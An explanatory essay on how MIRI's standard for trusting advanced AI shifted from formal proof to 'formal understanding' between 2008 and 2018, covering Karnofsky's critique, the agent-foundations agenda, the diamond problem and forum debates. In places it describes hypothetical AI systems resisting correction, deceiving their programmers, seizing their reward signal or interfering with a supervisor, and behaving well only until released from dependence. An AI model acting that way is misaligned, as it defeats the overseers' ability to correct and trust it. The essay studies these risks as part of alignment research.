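# From Proof to Deconfusion: MIRI's Standards for Safe AI, 2015 to 2018

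## What did MIRI mean by provably Friendly AI?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of artificial intelligence more capable than people. It began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and took its present name in 2013, when it also turned to technical research full time. The old name refers to I. J. Good's 1965 idea that a machine able to improve its own design would keep improving and soon far surpass human intelligence. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues described the institute's purpose as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from such an "intelligence explosion".

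Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's leading researcher, proposed the term "Friendly AI", with a capital F, for an AI built to have specified motives that are good for people, and for the techniques for building one. Most researchers now use the term "alignment", both for the property of an AI system that reliably pursues goals beneficial to people and for the research aimed at achieving it.

Assurance is justified confidence, before a system runs, that it will not cause a catastrophe. For a bridge it comes from calculation plus a safety margin, for a new drug from trials, and for some computer chips from mathematical proof. A research programme's standard of assurance is the kind and strength of justification it considers necessary. People who want the same aligned AI can disagree about this standard. MIRI's earliest standard was modelled on the mathematical proofs used for chips. From the end of 2014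 it asked for a formal understanding of how a reliable agent reasons, and in 2018 it described its aim as removing basic confusion.

### Choosing a design one can predict

Yudkowsky argued for the early standard in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", his chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic. He starts from the computer science result that no general procedure can decide what an arbitrary program computes, or even whether it multiplies numbers correctly. Engineers can still build chips that multiply and rightly trust them, because they keep to designs they understand.

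Yudkowsky's other example is a bridge. An engineer can state that a bridge will carry at least 30 tons without working out how every possible heap of steel behaves. She picks one structure she can make that claim about, and leaves a margin so that she doesn't need an exact limit. He adds that a rigorous argument for the rough figure may still need much of the theory that an exact figure would require.

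For AI, the task is then to select one powerful optimisation process "whose beneficial effects can legitimately be asserted". An optimisation process, in his usage, is any system that hits small targets in a large space of possibilities. A chess player can't predict a stronger opponent's individual moves, since anyone who could would play at least as well, but can still predict that the opponent will win. Assurance about a machine smarter than its makers therefore has to concern the target it steers towards, rather than a list of what it will do.

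Yudkowsky worried less about ignorance than about false confidence. He thought people could survive not knowing how to build a Friendly AI if they recognized their ignorance. The disaster would come from builders who put together algorithms that happened to work, understood the whole poorly, and believed the result would be benign. His essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* suggests why builders might make this mistake. They can vividly imagine a rival finishing first or their company running out of money, but he doubted that killing everyone by mistake felt as real to them.

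The chapter uses a story about an army project to detect camouflaged tanks to explain why running a system and watching it is not enough to establish that it is safe. The researchers had 200 photographs, half with tanks and half without, and trained a neural network on 100 of them. It classified the other 100 perfectly. The Pentagon then found that it did no better than chance on new pictures, because the tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and those of empty forest on sunny ones. Yudkowsky says the story may be apocryphal, so it is not evidence, but it illustrates how a test can miss a flaw when the test data share a hidden assumption with the training data. Similarly, no earlier test covers the situation of an AI that has become more capable than its makers.

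Engineers of more ordinary systems had run into a related limit. According to a passage on autonomous military systems quoted in MIRI (2014), testing all possible states and inputs was becoming impossible, so engineers could say only that a system *appears* safe after a given amount of testing. MIRI concluded that an AI acting on its own in arbitrary domains looks particularly hard to verify.

### Why self-modification seemed to call for proof

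People who heard of Friendly AI often told Yudkowsky that it was impossible, because a sufficiently powerful AI could rewrite its own code and break any constraint. He replied that this confuses ability with motive. He would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he now prefers that people not die. An AI with access to its own source code would likewise judge a change of goals by its present goals, and would usually have reason to reject it.

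A harder problem is that an AI may want to keep its goals but change them by mistake. Yudkowsky proposes using proof to avoid such mistakes, modeled on how engineers verify a chip with 155 million transistors, which nobody can patch after it ships. A person chooses the next lemma, an intermediate statement on the way to the final theorem. A complex program searches for a formal proof of that lemma, and a simple program, the verifier, checks every step.

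Dividing the work between people and search programs makes up for the weaknesses of each. Automated search alone is overwhelmed by an exponentially growing number of possibilities. Human mathematicians can find their way through larger problems, but their proofs are informal and sometimes wrong. The verifier rejects a bad step from either, so nobody has to trust the person or the search program. This is why Yudkowsky could write that a formal proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as one of ten. He suggested that a sufficiently advanced AI might combine both abilities when it modifies its own code, being inventive enough to design large changes and reliable enough to verify them.

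He presented the method tentatively, as "one way" in which an AI "might remain knowably stable in its goals". He chose not to explore it in detail in the chapter and referred readers to a 2003 work by Jürgen Schmidhuber for a related notion. The same passage appears in the draft by Yudkowsky (2006), so the comparison with chips was at least two years old when the book appeared, and it had still not been developed into a theory.

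Some arithmetic shows why ordinary reliability looked inadequate. It is an illustration, and neither the probability nor the number of rewrites comes from the chapter. Suppose that each rewrite corrupts the system's goals with probability *p*, independently of all the others. The goals survive *n* rewrites with probability

(1 − *p*)^*n*

which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. For *p* at one in a million and *n* at one million, that is about 0.37. An error rate that would be excellent for a single change leaves the original goals with little better than a one-in-three chance. To hold survival at 99% over the same million rewrites, *p* would have to fall to about one in a hundred million, and to show by testing alone that it was that low, with the usual 95% confidence, would take some 300 million trials without a failure.

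The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Strictly, the formula holds only if the chance of corruption stays at *p* for each rewrite, given that every earlier one went well, and that chance might change. If the system gets better at checking itself and *p* halves with every rewrite, the total risk stays below two in a million however long the process runs. If *p* rises because the code becomes more intricate, the probability that the goals survive falls below 0.37. If the same routine approves every rewrite, they may all succeed or all fail depending on whether that routine is sound, and then the probability of survival is 1 − *p* whether there are ten rewrites or ten million. The calculation also treats a loss of the original goals as permanent. The pill argument supports this, since an AI that has come to want something else has no motive to change back.

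On this view, proof is attractive because it brings many separate risks of error closer to a single shared risk. When a verifier accepts a proof for each rewrite, errors in reasoning no longer accumulate with *n*. Apart from hardware faults, the remaining risk is that the verifier, the axioms or the statement proved is mistaken, and nobody can tell from the proof alone how likely that is.

### Three things a proof might establish

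"Provably Friendly" can refer to at least three different achievements, and much of the later argument depends on keeping them apart.

The most familiar kind of proof shows that code meets a specification. In chip verification, for example, the specification defines multiplication in formal language, and the proof shows that the circuit satisfies that definition. Such a proof protects against what Yudkowsky calls technical failure, where the system does not work the way its builders think it does. Later advocates of proof have mostly sought this kind. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want powerful AI that provably satisfies "human-specified requirements". They expect advanced AI to help with the verification, though people would still have to write the right requirements. They call this approach the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AI at a general level.

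The chip passage is about proving that an AI's goals survive self-modification, which requires a proof about the relation between a system and its successor. This is harder than checking a fixed circuit, because the successor will go on to approve further changes, and the AI must have grounds to trust its successor's reasoning before that successor exists. Here MIRI ran into a problem in mathematical logic known as the Löbian obstacle. Such a proof also doesn't depend on what the goals are, so it could guarantee the preservation of a disastrous goal as well as a good one.

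Another claim is that the specification captures what people want. If it doesn't, the result is what the chapter calls philosophical failure, which means building the wrong thing, so that even success helps nobody. Yudkowsky's example is a programmer who builds an AI to implement communism, or any other favourite political system, in the belief that it will make people happy. The programmer has made the political system the AI's final goal instead of a means to happiness, so the AI has no way to reconsider it after learning its actual effects. Yudkowsky contrasts this with errors of fact, which a well-built AI could correct. Programmers who believed that the Sun goes round the Earth could still build an AI that discovered otherwise, provided they got the rules of inference right.

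Yudkowsky's other example is a borderline case. Bill Hibbard had proposed in 2001 that machines learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and that designers then hard-wire the result as the machines' basic values. Yudkowsky asked whether a network trained on smiling faces would also accept a tiny picture of a smiley, and whether a superintelligence built on it would fill the galaxy with such pictures. Hibbard objected that the tank analogy does not apply to reinforcement learning in general. Whether or not he is right, a machine could be correctly proven to maximise the output of its happiness detector and still produce a horrible outcome.

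This last gap differs in kind from the others, because a proof connects one formal statement to another and what people want is not a formal statement. One can argue that a specification matches what people want, test it on cases, or prove that it has some desirable property, but at some point a person has to judge whether the specification means the right thing.

The chapter's ideal is therefore narrower than its later reputation. Its explicit hope is that machine-checked proof could help an AI keep its goals through many rewrites. Proof that code meets a specification is the model for this hope and presumably part of it. The passage does not claim that anyone could prove the goals themselves good, and the pages on philosophical failure give reasons to expect trouble with that.

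### Karnofsky's objection and the reply

Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and later led the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, according to the page about him on LessWrong, the discussion forum where most of this argument took place. On 11 May 2012 he published a long critique there, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which explained why GiveWell did not recommend the institute to donors.

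In his opening objection, Karnofsky supposed that the institute had built a vastly superhuman AI and had a formal argument that the AI's utility function (the quantity it acts to maximise) was Friendly. He also supposed that the institute thought the argument airtight, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked it. Even then, he put the probability of a catastrophic outcome above 90%, though he admitted that he had no tight argument for the number.

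Karnofsky quoted Wei Dai, a participant in the forum, who pointed to cryptography. Even after decades of practice, cryptographers still prove a scheme secure and later discover that the proof was wrong or that their formal definition of "secure" missed something. Friendliness looked harder to formalise than security, and researchers would have to do it without decades of practice. Karnofsky thought Dai understated the problem. A definition of safety can fail because it misstates the programmers' values, or because the values themselves are catastrophic in some way nobody foresaw. Even if the utility function is sound, the AI's model of the world might contain a flaw that shows only after the AI has substantially changed its surroundings. By the institute's own account, small errors in such places are fatal. Karnofsky argued that complex plans usually fail without feedback from experience,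 and that this plan would stake the world on an untested theory.

Karnofsky's objection is mostly about the link between the specification and human wishes, while the chip comparison is about keeping goals stable. To that extent, the two sides were talking about different proofs. His point still holds, because keeping a system's goals stable provides no assurance if the goals are wrong. The weakest link limits overall confidence, so verifying the other links more carefully adds little.

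In his second objection, Karnofsky described an alternative to an "agent", which he called a "tool". An agent works out the best action and carries it out, whereas a tool only displays it, as Google Maps displays the best route and leaves the user to decide whether to take it. People could inspect a very capable tool's reasoning and use the tool to experiment with a utility function before building that function into an agent. He concluded that the institute was, if anything, raising the risk by laying the groundwork for Friendly agents, though he thought its work was more likely to have no effect.

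Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, had read a draft. He replied that some of the complaints were correct, especially those about past organisational competence, and that the rest were incorrect but the institute had never answered them clearly in writing. Fuller responses had followed by September 2012. On the objection about theory, the institute agreed that Friendly AI was very hard and added a few worries of its own, such as that an AI's values might shift when it revises its basic picture of what exists. It said it had only ever claimed that the theory would reduce risk. It therefore thought the objection mattered only if tools were a safer route, and it believed they were not much safer.

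One reply in the comment thread of *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* allowed that tools and agents might differ somewhat in safety, but held that getting the mathematics right is not much easier for a tool than for an agent, even if the word "tool" sounds safer. A system administrator in the thread wrote that, in daily work, a script starts by answering a question and, once it does so reliably, gets permission to act with as little human input as possible.

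The reply about tools is partly convincing, but it does not defeat Karnofsky's central argument, because it gives up the claim to certainty and barely addresses the absence of feedback. If proof only lowers the risk, one needs to know by how much, and the institute offered no estimate to compare with Karnofsky's 90%. The two positions differ mainly on whether experiments on a weaker or more confined system are good evidence about a powerful one that acts freely. Karnofsky thought they could be, while the tank story is meant to show that they can mislead badly and without warning. Neither side had a way to settle this in 2012, and they did not even agree that it was the main question. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that for a while he had thought his chief disagreement with most MIRI supporters was over whether a tiny chance of an enormous benefit justifies a donation.

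### The turn to research

Karnofsky had also complained, with some basis, that the institute spent most of its time on things other than AI or the theory of Friendliness. According to notes dated February 2011, he asked its staff for a full list of activities, and the first item was a plan for a panel of experts to sort out the academic literature on popular but poorly understood topics such as diet. In 2012 he noted that its core staff seemed to give more attention to LessWrong posts and "rationality training".

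In 2013 MIRI changed its emphasis along with its name. The first of its numbered technical reports, Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), examined what returns an AI would get from reinvesting its intelligence in improving itself. In October, according to Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky told Karnofsky that he would next write up a set of open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible. Other staff were organising research workshops, and Paul Christiano was developing a result from the workshop of November 2012 on probabilistic metamathematics, roughly the study of how a formal system can assign probabilities to statements about itself. Muehlhauser was still running small pilot projects to see what worked in outreach as well as in research. But the institute now had mathematical problems that outsiders could examine, and when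 it gathered them into an agenda in December 2014, it no longer made proof the standard.

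## What standard did highly reliable agent design put in place of proof?

MIRI began to back away from the phrase "provably Friendly" more than a year before it published its agenda. In an October 2013 MIRI blog post, *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, Muehlhauser explained why such phrases mislead. He used cryptography as his model, which Wei Dai had cited in criticizing the institute in 2012.

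In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that nobody could break his encryption system without being able to factor a certain large number. Cryptographers call a system with this kind of proof "provably secure". Muehlhauser pointed out that nobody has proved factoring to be hard, so the security depends on an assumption. The formal definition of security may also leave out something an attacker can do. Ron Rivest soon noticed that Rabin's system became much easier to break if an adversary could trick its user into decrypting a text of the adversary's choosing. Other attacks exploit error messages, or the power a computer draws while it runs the code. The proof itself can also be wrong. In 2007 one team published a "provably secure" digital signature with a four-page proof that contained an error nobody had caught, and two years later another team showed that the signature was easy to break.

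Muehlhauser applied the last two points, which Dai had made about Friendly AI, to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to reason across as many domains as a person. Like Dai, he expected friendliness to be harder to specify than security, because the job involves a lot of philosophy and people are bad at philosophy. A proof would complement testing and give builders more confidence, but no guarantee.

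This concedes much of what Karnofsky had argued the year before, but Muehlhauser still treated proof as a requirement. "If we prove it correct, it might work," he wrote, and without a proof it "definitely won't work". A footnote loosened the requirement, explaining that MIRI did not expect anyone to verify a whole AGI and that perhaps only the top layer of control would need a form that allowed proofs.

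In another footnote Muehlhauser wrote that MIRI's staff tried to avoid "provably Friendly", and that he could not find Yudkowsky using it. A year later he added several similar phrases that a reader had sent him. In October 2008 Yudkowsky had written of "provably correct Friendly AI", and that December he had called "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic self-modifications" part of the only route he could see to a Friendly AI. But a 2005 mailing-list message supports Muehlhauser's reading of what Yudkowsky meant. In it Yudkowsky said, as he later did in his chapter, that the important property of a proof is that its length doesn't make it less reliable so long as the axioms are consistent. He did not think proofs gave certainty, since for all anyone knows the axioms might be inconsistent.

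### Formal understanding

On 23 December 2014, MIRI released *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, an agenda by its researchers Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) asked what could justify confidence that a smarter-than-human system is aligned. They held that it is not enough for the system to seem aligned, or for builders to test it extensively and have a gut feeling that its good behaviour will continue outside the tests. Builders also need a formal understanding of why the system should behave well in use.

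They split this understanding into knowing precisely what problem the designers intend the system to solve and knowing precisely why this practical system should solve that abstract problem. In 2014 theorists could begin only the first part, because the second requires an actual smarter-than-human design to reason about.

A proof of correctness needs a specification, and nobody knew how to write one for an agent that acts in the real world, even with a goal much simpler than human welfare. The first part of formal understanding is the search for that specification. In the second part, a proof could show that a design solves the specified problem, but a looser argument that the design approximates the ideal solution might also count.

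MIRI stated this standard more strongly in some documents than in others. Its announcement, *Our new technical research agenda overview*, calls a theoretical understanding "necessary" for justified confidence. The report itself calls it "important" and adds that in safety-critical applications it is "crucial that the theory come first". A revised edition, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), keeps the 2014 report number but has a new title, which MIRI announced in 2016 to distinguish the work from a second agenda on machine learning. This edition requires only that "certain theoretical insights" come first, and it says they would make aligned systems "markedly" easier to design, where the earlier edition said "drastically". MIRI never quite settled whether theory was a standard of assurance, as "necessary" implies, or only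 a recommended line of research, as "important" implies.

Soares restated the position in July 2015 in *MIRI's Approach*, a fundraiser essay posted on LessWrong. He wrote that extensive testing is essential but not sufficient, and that builders should also understand how the system searches for solutions and why they can expect it to find only satisfactory ones. He did not require proof.

By 2015 MIRI had changed its view of what builders must have before they run a system, but had only clarified its view of what a proof can promise. Yudkowsky had disclaimed certainty in 2005, and his 2008 chapter already relied on engineers choosing designs they understand. In 2013 MIRI held that building without a proof meant certain failure. By 2015 it held that builders who didn't understand their system had no justification for confidence in it, and that a proof was one possible way to express that understanding.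 MIRI's people kept to the later position. Soares wrote in 2017 that AGI code need not be proven safe, and the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It*, his 2025 book with Yudkowsky, goes further. Its page "Are you saying we need provably safe AI?" answers no, and says a proof that a superintelligence will be good is "probably not possible even in principle". Its example is an attack called rowhammer, in which rapidly rewriting the memory cells on either side of a protected cell can disturb it electromagnetically and change its contents, even where a proof about the idealised circuit rules this out.

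The new standard is more realistic than the old slogan but harder to apply. Two people who distrust each other can run the same proof checker, but no such check exists for understanding. Soares and Fallenstein do not say how to tell whether the second part has been achieved, so two competent researchers could look at the same theory and machine and disagree about whether the theory explains the machine.

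### Three branches, and what they left out

The agenda has a branch for each of three challenges. Highly reliable agent design (HRAD) aims to build an agent that will reliably pursue whatever goals its makers give it. Error tolerance aims to make the agent cooperate when its programmers correct it, since early versions will certainly contain mistakes and most goals give an agent reason to resist being changed. Value specification aims to get the agent to learn what people want. The agenda's example of failure is a system built to cure cancer that steals resources and kidnaps test subjects. Its designers wanted a cure "without doing anything bad", but understanding that phrase requires a great deal of shared human knowledge.

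HRAD covers four of the six research topics: how an agent should model a world that contains it, make decisions, reason about logical facts it can't yet work out, and reason about agents smarter than itself. Soares and Fallenstein gave it the most space because it had produced the most questions people could work on at the time. They did not claim it was the most important branch. Like a proof of stable goals, HRAD would not help if the goals were wrong.

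MIRI chose problems by four criteria. A problem should be tractable today. It should be uncrowded, meaning that ordinary AI research is unlikely to solve it anyway. It should be focused, meaning that a solution would help to build aligned systems specifically, not just intelligent systems in general. It should also be one that people cannot safely hand over to an AI.

The last criterion rests on a difference in incentives. An AI with poor eyesight has reason to improve its computer vision, because better vision helps with almost any goal, but an AI with reason to deceive its programmers can't be trusted to design AIs that don't deceive. Soares and Fallenstein argued that too little was known about decision theory even to build a system that decides well enough in a restricted domain and have it work out a better theory. They compared this to Bayesian inference, the standard rule for revising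 probabilities in the light of evidence. Someone who knows the rule could ask a machine for ever better approximations of it, but someone who had never heard of it would have to ask for "good ways to update probabilities" and would have trouble judging the answer.

The agenda satisfies the focus criterion less clearly than the others. Some readers thought decision theory and logical uncertainty sounded like general AI theory. Soares and Fallenstein agreed that progress might help people build intelligent systems of any kind, but maintained that it would help alignment more. They may be right, but they supported this claim mainly by analogy with chess.

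Soares and Fallenstein left out program verification, the technique behind Yudkowsky's comparison with chips, under the criterion about crowding. They called it "absolutely crucial" for extremely reliable programs, but a lively community was already studying it. Soares (2015), in *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda*, gives the same reason and adds that formal verification for near-future systems already received significant funding. The omission therefore doesn't mean that MIRI had lost faith in proof. Soares and Fallenstein did, however, see a limit to existing verification methods. These could ensure that a military drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but an artificial general running an entire war would be a different problem, because it would have far more freedom to invent strategies that nobody foresaw.

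### The diamond problem

To find problems that fit these criteria, Soares asked what researchers would "still be unable to solve, even if the challenge were far simpler". He most often simplified by assuming unlimited computing power. Many AI problems then become solvable in principle, and the remaining work is to find an approximation that needs less computing power. He placed most of the field, including deep learning, in this category. MIRI would work on problems that nobody could solve even by brute force.

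Computer vision is one of the problems that brute force can handle, under a peculiar condition. Imagine an indestructible box that displays a picture, asks questions about it and scores the answers. The brute-force program treats every Turing machine up to some size (the standard mathematical model of a computer program) as a hypothesis about the box. It discards those that disagree with what the box has done so far and gives the shorter ones more weight. Then it picks the actions with the highest predicted score. In symbols, it chooses the sequence of actions *a* that maximises

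Σ 2^(−*ℓ*(*h*)) × *R*(*h*, *a*)

where the sum runs over the surviving hypotheses *h*, *ℓ*(*h*) is the length of *h* in bits, and *R*(*h*, *a*) is the total score that *h* outputs when it receives the actions *a*.

Suppose that two hypotheses survive, one of 10 bits and one of 12. The shorter gets four times the weight, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If the first plan scores 5 under the short hypothesis and 0 under the long one, its expected score is 4.0. If the second plan scores 3 and 9, its expected score is 4.2, so the method chooses it. The calculation doesn't depend on how either hypothesis works internally, because each includes the score in its output. The method would work even if the code of both were incomprehensible.

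The box has to be indestructible because the method judges sequences of actions only by the score they produce, regardless of how they produce it. If some sequence would break the box open and fix its output at the maximum, an exhaustive search will find and choose it.

For a case without a score, Soares imagined a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to the internet and to robotic factories and laboratories, whose only goal is to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. Diamond here means carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms, and the machine may take apart anything to get the carbon. Roughly, the program has to model the world, predict the outcome of each plan, and rank those outcomes.

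For the model, brute force can again find Turing machines that reproduce everything the sensors have recorded. One might keep a list of atoms and their positions. Another might compute the evolution of quantum fields and contain nothing that looks like a list of atoms.

For the prediction, the computer can run each hypothesis forward under each plan, but what comes out is only future sensor readings. (There is also a difficulty about what "would happen" if the system took an action that it is not in fact going to take, which belongs to decision theory.)

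The method plainly fails at the ranking. The formula now needs a term *D*(*h*, *a*), the amount of diamond in the world that *h* describes, in place of *R*(*h*, *a*). The score *R* is in a known place in the output, but the diamond, if it is represented at all, is in the internal state of *h*, in a code that nobody chose. A routine that counts carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours would work on a model that lists atoms but find nothing to count in one that describes quantum fields. The computer needs models it can inspect, and its concept of a covalent bond has to keep referring to the same things after it learns that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. Nobody knew how to write a program that did this for a computer of any size.

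Having a human supervisor press a button whenever the machine seems to be making diamond only partly solves this problem. Programmers can identify the button's signal by hand, so the machine can go back to maximising a score. But it would then be working for button presses rather than diamond, and the supervisor, unlike an indestructible box, is vulnerable to interference. Soares added that a signal controlled by a much less intelligent person will not always be enough to define correct behaviour in a highly intelligent system.

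The example shows a gap in theory. The best formal account of a general agent in 2015 was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that maximises reward, and it covered goals about the agent's inputs but not goals about the world. It is less clear whether this gap matters for safety. A machine trained on many examples might learn to make diamond quite well, using concepts that nobody had written down or could inspect. Soares would reply that this is exactly the sort of machine he feared, because nobody could say why it would keep making diamond. So the argument works for people who already accept the standard of formal understanding, but gives others less reason to adopt it.

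### The supporting cases

Soares's main evidence against relying on tests was an experiment that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported in 2002. They used a genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies the designs that score best, to evolve an oscillating circuit on a circuit board. One of the evolved circuits had no capacitors, an essential part of any oscillator a person would design. Instead, it used the tracks on the board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Soares observed that anyone who wanted a circuit for use on other boards would have been disappointed. Extensive tests on a simulated board would not have revealed this problem if the simulation ignored the tracks' ability to pick up radio signals.

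The case is good evidence that a search process will exploit features its designers didn't think of, but weaker evidence for theory over testing. Moving the board to a room without computers would have exposed the trick in minutes, so the experiment mostly supports testing under varied physical conditions. A formal theory would have shown the designers that nothing in the search favored robust circuits, but they would still have had to think of radio. As rowhammer shows, an incomplete picture of the physics can undermine a theoretical argument as easily as a simulation. Soares's point is strongest for machines that have no equivalent of the other room, because running them in earnest is the first real test.

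A LessWrong reader asked whether there were other examples, since MIRI cited this one so often. Soares answered that it was the first that came to mind and that he had written all the texts that cited it. From memory, he named two more: a 1997 work by Thompson on artificial evolution in the physical world and Yaeger's 1994 PolyWorld simulation.

He used chess to illustrate how theory comes before practice. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, must be a hoax. It was, but he argued this partly on the grounds that no machine could play chess, because each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the last and no chess move does. Claude Shannon's 1950 paper answered this objection. A finished game scores 1 for a White win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a Black win. On White's turn, a position's value is the highest among the positions White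 can move to. On Black's turn, it is the lowest among those Black can move to. Working backwards from the finished games gives perfect play.

No computer can carry this out in full, because about 30 legal moves per turn over 80 turns makes some 30^80 possible games, or roughly 10^118. By Soares's count, it took another forty-six years to reach Deep Blue, which beat the world champion. But with the definition, programmers knew what their shortcuts were meant to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein thought it would be hard to justify confidence in any chess heuristic without that definition.

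The analogy holds for the first part of formal understanding, since the definition states exactly what playing well means. It is much less encouraging for the second part, because a practical program looks some moves ahead and then estimates the value of the positions it reaches, and the theory of game trees gives no useful bound on the error in those estimates. Programmers learned how good their programs were by having them play games. A theory can therefore be indispensable for designing a system and still provide little assurance about it.

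Soares's closest parallel was probability theory. For hundreds of years, people who tried to formalise uncertainty ran into paradoxes, until Andrey Kolmogorov and others gave the subject sound foundations. AI designers now use those foundations to describe what a learning system assumes and which hypotheses it has ruled out in advance. Soares conceded that neural network researchers could probably have got quite far without them, but claimed that they would have found it harder to make their algorithms reliable. The history partly supports him, though insurers and gamblers had been calculating useful odds long before Kolmogorov, and their successes and failures helped to show what a theory had to explain.

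He also cited Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, whose theory of computation came before practical computers, and inferred that people are reasonably successful at laying theoretical foundations decades ahead. However, he cited only successes and did not count the attempts that failed. In his March 2015 summary, Soares had offered two other precedents. Butler Lampson studied covert channels, hidden routes by which a program can leak information, two decades before anyone observed them in the wild, and theorists wrote algorithms for quantum computers long before anyone had built a large one.

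Soares and Fallenstein accepted that application has often preceded theory, but argued that theory should come first where mistakes can kill people. Even there the historical record is mixed, because builders put up bridges for centuries before anyone could calculate the loads, and learned from the ones that fell. The case for theory first therefore depends on the belief that people will not be able to learn from a superintelligence's failures in the same way. If early failures are small and informative, the historical record supports Karnofsky's preference for experiment at least as much as it supports MIRI's preference for theory.

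### Readers' objections in 2015

The longest challenge on LessWrong came from a reader, Jacob Cannell. He thought So8res was applying the habits of an older computer science, which sought exact solutions, to a field where everything is an approximation. He saw machine learning as more like computer graphics, where nobody proves that a new rendering technique is better than an old one. The trade-offs are too complex to analyse, so people try the new technique and look at the results.

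Soares replied that he expected no exact solutions. Even AIXI can never be certain what its environment is, and he would be astonished if a good theory of world-models did not involve a lot of statistics. But he did not accept that this left only complicated heuristics. Expert systems in the 1970s reasoned from databases of logical sentences using many ad hoc rules, and their designers could have said that the world was too messy for anything better. Then Judea Pearl and others formalised probabilistic graphical models, which represent how uncertain facts depend on one another, and these replaced a whole class of improvised methods. Soares believed that AI was missing more tools of this kind.

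Cannell disputed the history. As he remembered it, graphical models replaced expert systems in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis. Hand-built rules continued to dominate robotics, vision and speech recognition for decades, until neural networks displaced most of them. If he is right, theory only improved the field, and a less well-understood method transformed it.

He also objected to the diamond test itself. He suggested that unlimited computing power might make a problem harder by tempting researchers to model the distant future in full detail, since defining a goal over such a vast model is nearly impossible. Soares answered that extra computing power can't make a problem harder, because anyone who has too much can leave some unused. That is true, but assuming limitless power might still direct researchers' attention to the wrong place, as another reader, Kaj Sotala, pointed out.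 Sotala suspected that the puzzle about diamond and quantum mechanics arises only for an agent like AIXI, which looks for one true model of everything. A real system would switch between coarse and fine models as needed, and its designers would have to make sure that "carbon atom" meant the same thing in each. Sotala expected ordinary AI research to solve that problem, because no general intelligence could work without a solution.

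This was the most damaging objection, and Soares did not answer it in the thread. If Sotala was right, one of the agenda's central problems did not meet the agenda's own criterion of being uncrowded. It follows from Soares's logic that a problem unsolved with infinite computing power is also unsolved with a finite amount, but not that solving the infinite version would be a step towards solving the finite one. MIRI's research team had three people at the time, so choosing the wrong problem would have used up a good part of its effort.

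Readers also argued over what, other than theory, could replace proof. Cannell proposed testing safety early on a population of a hundred childlike AIs and breeding from the safest designs as they grew. Another reader objected that a guarantee obtained with small resources must still hold when the system has more, and Soares endorsed this reply. A reader called Manfred added that an AI that depends on people has reason to behave well whatever its goals are. A hundred successful tests would then all have the same explanation, so they would not be independent evidence. Cannell suggested simulated worlds in which the AI would not know it had creators. Manfred answered that a capable AI released into reality would learn whatever the simulation had left out and might then act very differently. This is the same problem as in the oscillator case, but with a more capable search.

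The reader who had objected to Cannell's tests proposed a standard somewhere between proof and experiment, the statistical guarantees of learning theory. These promise that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, a trained system will be wrong in at most a fraction *ε* of cases. In the simplest textbook setting, a learner chooses among *N* candidate rules, one of which is correct, and needs at most

(1/*ε*) × (ln *N* + ln(1/*δ*))

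examples. With 2^100 candidate rules, a 1% error rate and 99.9% confidence, that comes to about 7,600. The numbers are attractive, but the guarantee applies only if later cases come from the same source as the examples, which is what the tank story and the oscillator call into question. It also counts errors without regard to how bad they are. Another participant noted that the framework covers only supervised learning, in which every example comes with its correct answer, and has no place for learning over time. The proposer agreed that extending it was an open research problem.

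Near the end of his exchange with Cannell, Soares imagined asking a programmer from the future how an AGI builds its picture of the world. He strongly expected the programmer to explain the method, and wondered whether Cannell expected to hear that it was just a big neural net that had trained for a long time. Cannell thought the programmer would know in some detail what the circuits were doing. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, made a distinction that neither had made between the methods for training networks, which people understood fairly well, and the solutions that training finds, which they did not. He wrote that safety depends on the solutions. Judging a solution's safety means asking why that particular system should do what its designers intend, a question Soares and Fallenstein had left until there was a system to study.

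## Which problems did the agenda pose, and why did existing theory fail on them?

The four topics of highly reliable agent design are about stating exactly what problem an agent should solve, which is the half of formal understanding that theorists could begin without a machine to study. Mathematicians and philosophers already had precise accounts of ideal learning, choice and proof, but these work best for an agent outside the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey that later regrouped the agenda's problems, lists three advantages of such an agent. It has a known function from its actions to their results, can model its environment in every detail, and never has to reason about its own parts. A program running on a computer inside the world it is trying to change has none of these advantages.

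### Learning about a world that contains the learner

MIRI's starting point for world-models was a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. In it, a learner receives bits from its environment one at a time and has to predict each bit before it arrives. Soares and Fallenstein admired the theory because it settles which worlds the learner considers possible (every world a computer program could generate), how much weight each one gets at the start (more for simpler worlds), and how to score the learner (on its predictions).

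As in the brute-force program for the indestructible box, a program of *ℓ* bits starts with a weight of 2^(−*ℓ*), and the learner discards it once it outputs a wrong bit. The probability the learner gives to a next bit is the share of the remaining weight held by programs that output that bit. Suppose three programs survive, with lengths of 3, 5 and 5 bits and so weights of 4/32, 1/32 and 1/32. If the short program outputs a 1 next and the other two output a 0, the learner gives a probability of two thirds to 1.

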